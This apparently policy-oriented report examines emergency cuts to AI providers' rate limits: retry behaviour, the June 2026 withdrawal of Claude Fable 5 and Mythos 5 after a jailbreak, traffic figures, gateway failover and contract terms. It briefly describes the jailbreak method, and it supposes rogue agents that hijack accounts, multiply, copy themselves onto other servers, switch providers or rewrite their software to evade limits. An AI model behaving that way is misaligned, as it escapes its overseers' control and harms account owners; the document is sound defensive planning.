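Each request then leads to an average of 1 + *p* + *p*² ≈ 2.9 attempts. The servers receive 290,000 attempts a minute and still admit 10,000. OpenAI warns that retry loops inside other retry loops multiply requests. If the customer's program also tries three times, and the library makes three attempts each time, one request can turn into nine attempts. By the same calculation, the servers would then receive about 860,000 attempts a minute.

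Refusing a request takes far less computing power than answering it, so cutting the limit would reduce the load on the models. Retries would add load to the servers that check requests and enforce the cut. If those servers let requests through unchecked when overloaded, retries could unintentionally defeat the cut.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failure, perhaps one second, then two, then four. Programs also need to add a random delay, or all those refused at the same moment will retry together. Service Control lacked this randomness in June 2025, which is why its copies overloaded the database in Iowa when they restarted. In November, after Cloudflare restored normal traffic, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries overwhelmed its dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30 UTC. A provider that lifted a cut for everyone at once could expect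 a similar rush.

Providers can use the Retry-After header to influence when customers' programs retry. They could give customers different waiting times so that the programs don't all retry in the same second. Choosing the length of the wait is harder, because some sample programs in OpenAI's guide follow the header only up to one minute. If the wait is longer, they stop retrying and report an error. A 30-second wait would keep such programs running but let them retry repeatedly, while an hour's wait would stop the retries but cause visible failures for the people using them.

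## How quickly were two models withdrawn under a government order in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. One customer, who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the order. This is the closest case so far to an emergency cut at an AI provider, although Anthropic withdrew the two models completely rather than reducing anyone's limits.

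### The order

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. AWS also offered it in Bedrock and on the platform Anthropic runs there (AWS, 2026).

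Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

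Accounts of that Friday differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of failed attempts to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. Eastern call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes began after the formal order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The deadline was therefore either 2:30 p.m. or about 6:50 p.m., and Anthropic missed it by at least three hours.

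Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which was an export control. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access either model.

### The evening of June 12

| Eastern time | UTC | Time since the order | Event |
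|---|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | 21:21 | 0 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | 00:50 | 3 h 29 min | Claude's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | 01:01 | 3 h 40 min | A user still has Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code |
| 9:26 p.m. | 01:26 | 4 h 5 min | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:58 p.m. | 01:58 | 4 h 37 min | The same user's last successful API request |
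| 9:59 p.m. | 01:59 | 4 h 38 min | The user's next request fails |

The time of Anthropic's status notice comes from IsDown's copy, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and a second tracking site, Pulsetic (2026), recorded the same minute. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves the AWS notice, which covered all users in all regions despite its title. The user was Willison (2026), who wrote a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through the API about once a minute and logged each result.

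The notices don't establish exactly when access ended. Anthropic wrote "We've suspended access" in its notice more than an hour before Willison's last successful request. AWS reported only that Anthropic had asked for the revocation, so Bedrock customers may have lost the model earlier or later than 9:26 p.m. Willison's log is better evidence, but it covers one account on one service, and Anthropic may have cut off other customers at other times.

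The other sellers left less precise records. GitHub (2026) added a note dated June 12 to its launch announcement, saying it had suspended Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot. The note doesn't include a time, but even if GitHub dates its notes by Pacific time, it acted within ten hours of the order. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one gateway, also suspended Fable 5 for all users, but its notice, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, is undated.

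It is unclear how quickly Google Cloud and Foundry removed Fable 5. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the model's launch on June 9 but not its withdrawal or return. On June 30, Anthropic promised to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, so the model was evidently unavailable on all three by then.

Staff decisions and coordination probably took up most of the four and a half hours. Changes to settings at other large companies have spread to servers around the world within seconds or minutes, but Anthropic's staff had to read an unprecedented order, work out whether they could obey it without cutting off everyone, and contact the hosts. They also had advantages that they might not have in another emergency. The order arrived during working hours, at 2:21 p.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, and if the 1 p.m. Eastern call took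 place as described, the company had already had four hours' warning.

Such a delay would be damaging in an emergency that spread by itself. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and a full bucket could use 558 million tokens in 278 minutes. Agents that doubled their use every ten minutes could double it 27 times in that period if no limit stopped them first.

### Why everyone lost access

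The government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to the two models only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

The rules that Commerce invoked define foreign nationals to include anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organization not incorporated there, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Providers can already refuse requests from particular countries, but a block by country would have wrongly allowed access for a French engineer on a temporary visa in Texas and denied it to an American on vacation in Paris.

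Checking nationality was even harder for API customers. Anthropic knows which organization owns a key, but not who uses the apps that organization builds. The app's developer might not know its users' nationalities either.

The same problem would arise in throttling. A provider can quickly single out customers only by something it already records, such as their organization, usage tier, spending or choice of model. If a government wanted to slow down users of one nationality, or everyone without a verified identity, the provider would need to have collected that information before the emergency. Otherwise it would have to either ignore part of the order or, as Anthropic did, restrict far more people than the order required.

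### What happened to work in progress

Willison's final request failed with a 404 error, the code for something the server can't find. In the error message, Anthropic told him to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead, but it didn't redirect the request automatically. Retrying after a 404 is normally pointless, unlike after the 429 errors used in throttling.

On GitLab, a platform for software developers, users who selected Fable 5 in the AI chat got errors, and the failures set off alerts on GitLab's systems, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Engineers fixed this by removing the model from the service, and users had to choose another one manually.

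Cosmic, a smaller company that makes software for managing websites, automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. It told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that the agents would stay on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless someone switched them back.

Neither Anthropic's statement nor the AWS notice mentions answers that were in progress at the cutoff. A long answer might have finished normally, but an agent running on Fable 5 would have failed at its next step unless its program could switch to another model.

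Customers could switch easily because Anthropic left all its other models running. The case therefore shows little about how to reduce total AI activity. Work that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 still used tokens, and Anthropic didn't announce how much work moved or stopped.

### An easy model to withdraw

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and business customers couldn't use it until an administrator turned it on. Almost everyone who lost Fable 5 had been using something else the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have caused much more damage, and Anthropic might have taken longer to agree to it.

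Removing a named model is also a routine operation for a cloud host. Google Cloud shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1 and several preview models in July, according to its release notes. Those retirements were planned, but the final step is much the same. The host stops accepting requests for a particular name and doesn't have to decide how much access each customer should keep. A 90 percent cut, which nobody attempted in June, would require the hosts to lower separate quotas for different customers and regions and decide what to do about reserved capacity.

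AWS was an unusually willing host, since Amazon had raised the concern. But the government addressed its order to Anthropic, and AWS said in its notice that Anthropic had requested the revocation. A developer's request was apparently enough to get a model removed from a host's own service, which would be useful in an emergency before any government had acted.

The order applied to one developer. OpenAI's and Google's models stayed available, so customers could also move their work to a competitor. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the administration's request. This was a limited launch that took nothing away from OpenAI's existing customers, so it isn't evidence that rival developers could cut their running services together.

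The models themselves also did not resist. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and the models ran on servers that cooperative companies controlled. Agents that had stolen accounts at several developers could have switched to another company's model, and a system that had copied itself onto other servers would not have needed Anthropic's API.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

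Anthropic said that night that the order didn't explain the danger in detail. The order's legal grounds included the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. No interagency review took place, and Kessler said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration also maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

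Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws it revealed were minor. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic argued that if everyone had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

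Several outside experts agreed that the government had overreacted. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. Katie Moussouris, who examined the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Peter Girnus, another cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

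On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical case. If weaker models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't take the ability away from anyone. The government's best argument is that on June 12 nobody could be sure how much further the jailbreak might go. By Anthropic's own account, the model underneath Fable 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials who feared that someone would soon unlock that full capability had a reason to act before investigating.

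Throttling wouldn't have settled this dispute, because the government was worried about who could use the models and what they could do with them, not about how many tokens they used.

### The return of the models

Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the safer of the two models, remained unavailable for several more days.

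The list largely solved the problem of nationality because Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of approved organizations, as well as Anthropic's own. Anthropic therefore had to check only which organization a customer belonged to. A similar exemption on June 12 might have let some customers keep their access, but someone would have needed to prepare a list in advance.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often than before.

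Lutnick's June 30 letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or appeal. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models for testing, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

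Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 18 days offline, first on Anthropic's own services. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, according to a copy of its post on traeai (2026). Anthropic promised to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible" but set no date.

When Fable 5 returned, many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it through July 7, after which they would need usage credits. Anthropic didn't present this as a safety measure, but it shows that a provider can restore a model with lower usage limits, which would also be a sensible way to end an emergency withdrawal.

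## How much AI activity would lower limits stop?

Cutting every customer's limit by 90 percent would cut AI use by less than 90 percent, because a limit only sets a maximum. A customer that normally uses a twentieth of its limit could carry on as before.

Suppose customer *i* uses *u*ᵢ tokens a minute and has a limit of *L*ᵢ. If the provider lowers all limits to a fraction *a* of their usual value, the use that remains is

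Σ min(*u*ᵢ, *aL*ᵢ).

The sum adds up the smaller of each customer's usual use and its new limit. A cut therefore affects a customer only if *a* is less than *u*ᵢ/*L*ᵢ, the share of its old limit that the customer was using.

A hypothetical provider has ten customers, each with a limit of 10 million tokens a minute. One customer uses 9 million and the other nine use 1 million each, so the total is 18 million.

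| Cut to every limit | Large customer | Each small customer | Total use | Fall in total use | Most that all ten could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 18,000,000 | none | 100,000,000 |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14,000,000 | 22% | 50,000,000 |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 44% | 10,000,000 |
| 98.2% | 180,000 | 180,000 | 1,800,000 | 90% | 1,800,000 |

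Halving the limits removes less than a quarter of the traffic, all of it from one customer. Even the 90 percent cut doesn't affect the small customers, because their traffic exactly equals their new limit. To reduce total traffic by 90 percent, the provider has to cut the limits by 98.2 percent.

The last column matters if the emergency involves agents that are still multiplying. The formula is accurate only if no customer uses more after the cut than before. But each small customer has headroom, the gap between its use and its limit. After the limits are halved, agents running on the small customers' accounts could multiply until each account reached its new limit of 5 million tokens a minute. Total use would then be 50 million tokens a minute, almost three times what it was before the emergency.

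A provider could calculate beforehand how far to cut limits to reduce traffic by a given amount. Anthropic already shows each organization a chart of its highest input per minute in each hour alongside its limit, so the company presumably has the same figures for all its customers.

### Four ways to make the cut

The simplest rule is to cut everyone's limits equally, but the provider could also base new limits on recent use, or lower them for only one tier or one model. Comparing these rules requires adding a few details to the example.

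For the cut by tier, suppose five of the small customers are in a lower tier with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, while the large customer and the other four small ones keep their limit of 10 million. The two figures are Anthropic's Start and Scale limits for input to Claude Opus 5.5. For the cut by model, suppose all ten customers have a separate limit of 10 million for each model. The large customer uses 6 million of its 9 million tokens on the newest model, and each small customer uses half of its 1 million on that model.

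| 90% cut to | Large customer | Small customers, combined | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every limit | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Everyone's recent use | 900,000 | 900,000 | 1,800,000 |
| The lower tier's limits | 9,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 14,000,000 |
| The upper tier's limits | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| The newest model's limits, if nobody switches | 4,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 13,000,000 |
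| The newest model's limits, if the large customer switches | 9,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 18,000,000 |

Cutting every customer's limit by the same percentage harms those running close to their limits, who may not be the largest customers. Under a 90 percent cut, a startup using 1.8 million of its 2 million tokens would lose 89 percent of its traffic. A corporation using 3 million of its 40 million would lose nothing, because its new limit would be 4 million. Companies that planned their capacity carefully would therefore lose more of their traffic than those that asked for far more than they needed.

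Of the four rules, only a cut based on recent use reliably achieves the intended reduction. It harms all customers in proportion, including small ones whose whole business might depend on a million tokens a minute. Its effect also depends heavily on which period counts as recent. Suppose that agents on a hijacked account have grown from 100,000 tokens a minute last week to 5 million today. A 90 percent cut would leave them 500,000 if based on today's use, but 10,000 if based on last week's. The provider should therefore use a period from before the trouble began, although a company that launched its product yesterday would then get almost nothing.

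This rule requires a different limit for every customer, which is more work than applying one multiplier to all of them. But Anthropic's ramp limits already depend on each organization's recent peak, so at least one provider keeps the kind of record the rule needs.

Cutting the lower tier's limits affects students, hobbyists and new companies. In the example, it removes only 4 million tokens a minute because the large customer is not in that tier, so it is a poor way to reduce total activity.

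Cutting one model's limits harms companies that have built their products around that model. Everyone else can switch to another model and keep working, so the cut doesn't help when the problem is that too many agents are running.

### Would small customers bear the burden?

Under providers' present arrangements, it is fair to object that throttling would cut off small customers while large ones kept the capacity they had reserved. If a customer has reserved *R* tokens a minute and the provider leaves the reservation alone, the customer keeps min(*u*, *aL* + *R*). If the large customer in the example has reserved 8 million, then after a 90 percent cut to limits it can still use 1 million plus 8 million, which is the 9 million it was using. The cut doesn't reduce the small customers' use either, so it stops no activity.

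The objection supports including reservations in the cut rather than leaving everyone's limits alone. If the cut includes reservations, lowering all limits equally mainly affects the large customer in the example, because the small customers use far less than their limits allow.

To protect small customers, a provider could combine two rules, letting every customer keep their first 500,000 tokens a minute plus 10 percent of their recent use above that, with reserved capacity counted in the total. The large customer would keep 1.35 million tokens a minute and each small one 550,000. Total use would fall 65 percent to 6.3 million, with the large customer losing 85 percent and the small ones 45 percent. However, anyone with many accounts would get the first 500,000 tokens on each account.

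Lower limits would apply to some services that large customers pay extra for. OpenAI says its premium Fast mode shares rate limits with other service tiers, so a customer couldn't avoid a cut in those limits by paying for faster answers.

### How many tokens, and who uses them

Google's published figures are the most recent. Its API processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 22 billion in the second quarter, 16 billion in the first and 7 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google's *Q4 earnings call* describes an earlier figure in this series as tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers", so the series excludes the Gemini app and Google Search.

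OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, 20 times as many as two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. The figure reached about 15 billion in 2026.

AI use is growing so fast that even a large cut would only return it to a recent level. Halving Google's API traffic would take it back to the first quarter of 2026. A 90 percent cut would leave 3.2 billion tokens a minute, less than half the level of fall 2025.

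These totals also suggest that real customers have even more headroom than the invented ones. If 375 of OpenAI's customers each used the full Grow limit of 40 million tokens a minute on GPT-6 Astra, they would account for all 15 billion tokens. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's users include more than two million businesses. Many of them may only use ChatGPT, but Grow is so cheap to reach that it probably has thousands of customers. If it had 10,000, their limits for Astra would add up to 400 billion tokens a minute. A 90 percent cut would still leave 40 billion, well over twice OpenAI's reported traffic.

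How much a cut would stop therefore depends on how unevenly customers use the service, and the public evidence on that is patchy. The best of it is about revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's prospectus, reports that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of close to $4.6 billion. If their share of tokens was similar, cutting those two customers' use by 90 percent would have reduced Anthropic's total token use by about 22 percent.

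Some investors have guessed that the two accounts belong to the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, throttling them would slow down a very large number of programmers, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the account alone which programmer was running a dangerous agent.

Google reported in early 2026 that nearly 350 customers each processed more than 100 billion tokens. If that was in one month, they accounted for at least 8 percent of the API's traffic at the time, and possibly much more, because 100 billion is only the minimum for each customer. Microsoft expected more than 250 of its customers to use over a trillion tokens each in a year, or about 1.9 million a minute on average.

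Individual use is even more skewed. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI's heaviest internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone outside the company uses even more. The American Bazaar reported his estimate that the average person in the world uses about 100,000 a month, a millionth as much. That average is probably too low or excludes a lot of use, because multiplied by 8.2 billion people it comes to 820 trillion tokens a month, less than the 1.3 quadrillion that Google alone had reported the previous fall.

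A customer using as many tokens as OpenAI's heaviest user might not notice a deep cut in its limit. That user's 100 billion tokens, spread evenly over a 30-day month, come to 2.3 million a minute. A Grow customer would still be allowed 4 million a minute after a 90 percent cut.

If the customer did all this work in eight-hour days, 22 days a month, it would need about 9.5 million tokens a minute, and the cut would reduce its daytime use by 58 percent. But it could finish everything by running the agents overnight as well. The ceiling formula applies to each minute separately, so it overstates the effect of a cut on work that can wait.

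### Tokens and activity

A fall in tokens also doesn't mean an equal fall in what AI systems accomplish. When Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort, not real use or practical value. Much of an agent's token count comes from rereading its own instructions and history.

Customers can also learn to do the same work with fewer tokens. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, finance chief Sarah Friar describes changes to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol that improved how it kept its earlier reasoning and managed its working history, without changing the model itself. On ARC-AGI-3, a public set of reasoning tasks, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

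A customer that found a way to do all its work with one-sixth of the usage could absorb an 83 percent cut without producing any less. Making that change would probably take longer than an afternoon, so this is mainly a problem for cuts that last weeks. Agents that can rewrite their own software could also use this method to get more work done under a limit without breaking into anything.

### What customer limits don't reach

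Limits on API customers don't apply to the provider's own products. Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 30 billion a minute, came from all its products and APIs together. The API accounted for 7 billion a minute at around the same time, less than a quarter of the total, so a cut that covered only API customers would not have affected most of Google's token use in 2025. The API's share has probably changed since then, because API traffic has more than quadrupled. Google would have to restrict the Gemini app and the AI features in Search separately.

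Customer limits also do not apply to the developers' own staff. Friar wrote in July 2026 that agentic work through Codex accounted for 99.8 percent of weekly output tokens from internal use at OpenAI. If the emergency began with one of those agents, cutting every customer's limit to zero would not slow that agent.

The limits also don't cover training and experiments, and it is hard to tell how much computing power these use compared with serving customers. Friar's post doesn't divide OpenAI's computing power between the two. Rijo reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $7.7 billion on shared AI research in the third quarter, 71 percent more than a year before, but that figure doesn't show what share of Alphabet's computing power the research used.

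How much throttling reduces a developer's total activity depends heavily on the share of its computing power that serves customers. If that share is *s* and throttling reduces customer use by a fraction *c*, total activity falls by *sc*. A 90 percent fall in customer use therefore reduces the total by 63 percent if *s* is 70 percent, but by 27 percent if *s* is 30 percent.

Even that assumes the machines freed by the cut stay idle. A developer could give them to its researchers instead, and throttling customers would then speed up training of the next model. If the emergency concerned AI systems that were improving themselves inside a laboratory, throttling would be worse than doing nothing. An emergency plan should therefore specify what happens to the spare machines.

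Developers' rate limits can't restrict open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on their own or rented servers, where no provider checks requests. If customers use such a model through a cloud platform like Bedrock, the platform can restrict their use with its ordinary quotas. Access to rented servers could also be restricted, but a rate limit on tokens is the wrong tool for that.

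### Work that moves to another provider

When one provider cuts its limits, customers can send the refused work to another. If they move a share *d* of it, total AI use falls by only 1 − *d* of the apparent reduction. In the example, a 90 percent cut stops 8 million tokens a minute from the large customer. If the customer sends three quarters of those elsewhere, total use falls by 2 million tokens a minute.

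Some customers have automated this displacement with a gateway, a service that passes their requests on to several providers. In Cable (2026), in *OpenAI API Rate Limits*, a guide published by the gateway company Respan, the process has three steps:

1. The customer's program sends its request to the gateway, which tries OpenAI first.
2. If OpenAI returns a 429 error or a server error, the gateway retries according to the customer's rules.
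3. If OpenAI keeps refusing, the gateway sends the request to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has its own limits.

The program receives a normal answer, so the 429 "becomes a logline instead of a failed call". Cable recommends this arrangement for anyone who regularly sends more than about 100 requests a second. Respan sells gateways, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice is reasonable for a business that wants to stay online. In an emergency, the arrangement would let the heaviest users escape the cut within seconds, possibly without anyone at their companies learning that limits had been lowered.

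A provider could make automatic switching less likely by choosing a different error code. Cable's sample configuration switches when it receives a 429, 500, 502, 503 or 504. That list doesn't include 403, the code for a forbidden request, or the 404 that Anthropic returned when it withdrew Claude Fable 5. But programs that would have waited after a 429 may treat a 403 as permanent and stop trying, so the change could break some programs while reducing switching. Customers could also add the new code to their lists within minutes of hearing about it.

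Gateways could also help with throttling. Respan lets a company set a hard cap on the spending or request rate of each key, and its customers reach several providers through the same gateway. A company could therefore slow its own agents in one place, and a cooperative gateway operator could presumably turn off automatic switching for all its customers.

The second provider's own limits restrict how much work customers can move there in the first hours. Suppose the large customer in the example has a barely used standby account at OpenAI with a Grow limit of 40 million tokens a minute. Under OpenAI's rule of thumb for growth, traffic that starts at 1 million tokens a minute needs about 77 minutes to reach 8 million. A customer that already splits its work between two providers can shift it faster, because both accounts have a record of heavy use.

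The second provider also needs enough machines to take on the extra work. If OpenAI cut its API traffic from 15 billion tokens a minute to 1.5 billion and all the refused work went to Google, Google would have to process another 13.5 billion tokens a minute. Its API traffic grew by about 10 billion tokens a minute over the whole third quarter of 2026. Google would almost certainly have to refuse much of the extra work, so a deep cut by a leading provider would reduce total use for at least some hours even if no rival lowered its own limits. If a small provider made a similar cut, its rivals could easily absorb the refused work.

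Over weeks, displacement becomes a commercial threat. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over the next ten years and can't cancel 80 percent of that. Many of its large customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time. Cursor and GitHub Copilot already let their users choose models from several developers. Kahn also notes that replacing a model throughout a company is costly, which gives Anthropic some protection. But a provider that throttled alone for a month would have reason to fear losing some customers permanently, and would still have to pay for its computing power.

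If one developer's model has a dangerous flaw, it is good for a hospital to move its work to a rival's model. Such displacement defeats the purpose of lower limits only when the danger lies in the total amount of AI activity, or in agents that can run equally well on any capable model.

### The outages of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The outages are the closest thing to a test of what happens when several providers cut back together.

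| Company | What failed | Pacific time | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex | about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., followed later by a second period of errors | a routing error, for the first period |
| Anthropic | Claude's website, API, Claude Code and Cowork | over by 9:16 a.m. | an infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | Grok's apps and API, and Grok on X | up to about three and a half hours | an outage at its computing center in Memphis |

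SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that use its machines. Anthropic had secured the full capacity of a SpaceX data center in May, so their failures may have been connected. Nobody has confirmed that any of the three failures shared a cause.

The overlap shows that a second provider can be an unreliable backup. A gateway that switched from Claude to Grok that morning could have moved a customer from one failing service to another. The providers may also depend on the same data centers, so work that switches providers may still run in the same place.

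The outages are limited evidence about throttling, though. Xinhua reports that some users lost access for a while, but not how many, how much work stopped or how much moved to services that were still running, and it describes no damage beyond the lost access. Claude's status page showed elevated error rates, so some requests still succeeded, and a customer who kept retrying might get through by luck. After a deliberate 90 percent cut, each customer would know roughly how many tokens it had left and could save them for its most urgent work, if its software could identify that work.

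## Who may order or impose a cut, and what do contracts allow?

A provider can lower its standard rate limits on its own authority, because it hasn't promised most customers any minimum. Suspending customers or cutting their reserved capacity is legally harder. Governments can make a provider withdraw a named model, as the United States did in June 2026, but lawmakers didn't design those powers for cutting everyone's usage by a percentage.

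### Standard limits

Anthropic describes its rate limits as maximums, and Google doesn't guarantee its own. Anthropic offers ordinary API traffic only "best-effort availability". Its *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is" and don't promise that it will be uninterrupted. A customer whose limit fell overnight from 10 million tokens a minute to 1 million would have little legal ground for complaint.

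OpenAI has promised slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement with business customers, it warrants that its services will match its documentation "in all material respects", and that documentation includes the rate limits. If OpenAI cut a limit from 40 million tokens to 4 million while its guide still listed 40 million, a customer could argue that the service no longer matched the documentation. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by publishing the emergency limits when it applied them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, still list the Services Agreement among the contracts that may govern a customer's use.

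OpenAI must also notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, with 30 days' notice. A cut lasting six hours would probably be over before anyone used this right, but a cut lasting weeks could lead some customers to leave. Those with minimum spending commitments might hesitate, because the unpaid part falls due immediately unless they end the contract for cause. It isn't clear that a lower limit would count as cause.

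A provider could also reduce usage by raising prices, but the contracts make this slow. Anthropic's price changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, and OpenAI's after 14 days. Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) gives at least 30 days' notice of a price increase. None of the three contracts sets a similar waiting period for lowering a rate limit.

Providers can also use their contracts to enforce a cut. OpenAI forbids customers to circumvent rate limits or configure the service to avoid them, and AWS forbids using its services in ways intended to exceed quotas. Either company would have grounds to suspend a customer that opened extra accounts to escape an emergency limit, but neither rule prevents a customer from sending the same work to a competitor.

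### Suspending a customer

Cutting a customer to zero is a suspension, which needs a reason listed in the contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies it | a risk to, or attack on, Anthropic's services | use by the customer or its users that could cause a security risk or a credible risk of harm | use by the customer or its users that poses a security risk to AWS's services or anyone else |
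| Some other grounds | broken rules, legal prohibition, a material rise in costs, loss of a supplier | broken rules, legal requirement | possible fraud, material breach, unpaid bills |
| Notice | reasonable efforts to give it in writing | reasonable efforts, but none beforehand if necessary | immediate suspension on notice |

In the first section's example, agents break into company networks while the provider is still working out which accounts are running them. OpenAI and AWS could suspend those accounts once they found them. Suspending thousands of innocent customers as well would be harder to justify, because both contracts refer to danger from the customer's own use. OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to "narrowly tailor" its response to a security emergency.

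Anthropic's clause is broader in one respect, since the risk doesn't have to come from the suspended customer. But the risk must be to Anthropic's services, which here are working normally while harming someone else. Anthropic could argue that criminals hijacking its customers' accounts are attacking the service. That argument would be weaker if the agents were running on accounts their owners had opened and paid for.

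Throttling therefore has a legal advantage over suspension, because a provider can lower limits for everyone without accusing any customer of wrongdoing. OpenAI's clause, however, covers decisions to "limit or suspend" access, so a customer could argue that even a partial cut needs one of the listed reasons. OpenAI would have the stronger argument for standard limits, because it sets them itself and the agreement doesn't guarantee a particular number.

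If a person or agent using a customer's app is dangerous, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may act itself if the customer doesn't do so promptly. This avoids cutting off the app's other users, but "promptly" is a loose deadline for agents that double their use every ten minutes. If the danger were serious enough, OpenAI could instead limit all of the customer's use immediately.

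The notice rules would hardly delay any of these companies. AWS, for example, can give notice by posting it on its website. The notice takes effect immediately, even if the customer has not seen it, so a hospital could first learn that it has been suspended when its software starts failing.

Customers would have trouble recovering their losses. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension, and AWS can charge fees for the period of suspension. All three companies generally exclude lost profits and cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, so a customer might try to invoke that exception if a deliberate cut breached its contract.

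### Capacity under contract

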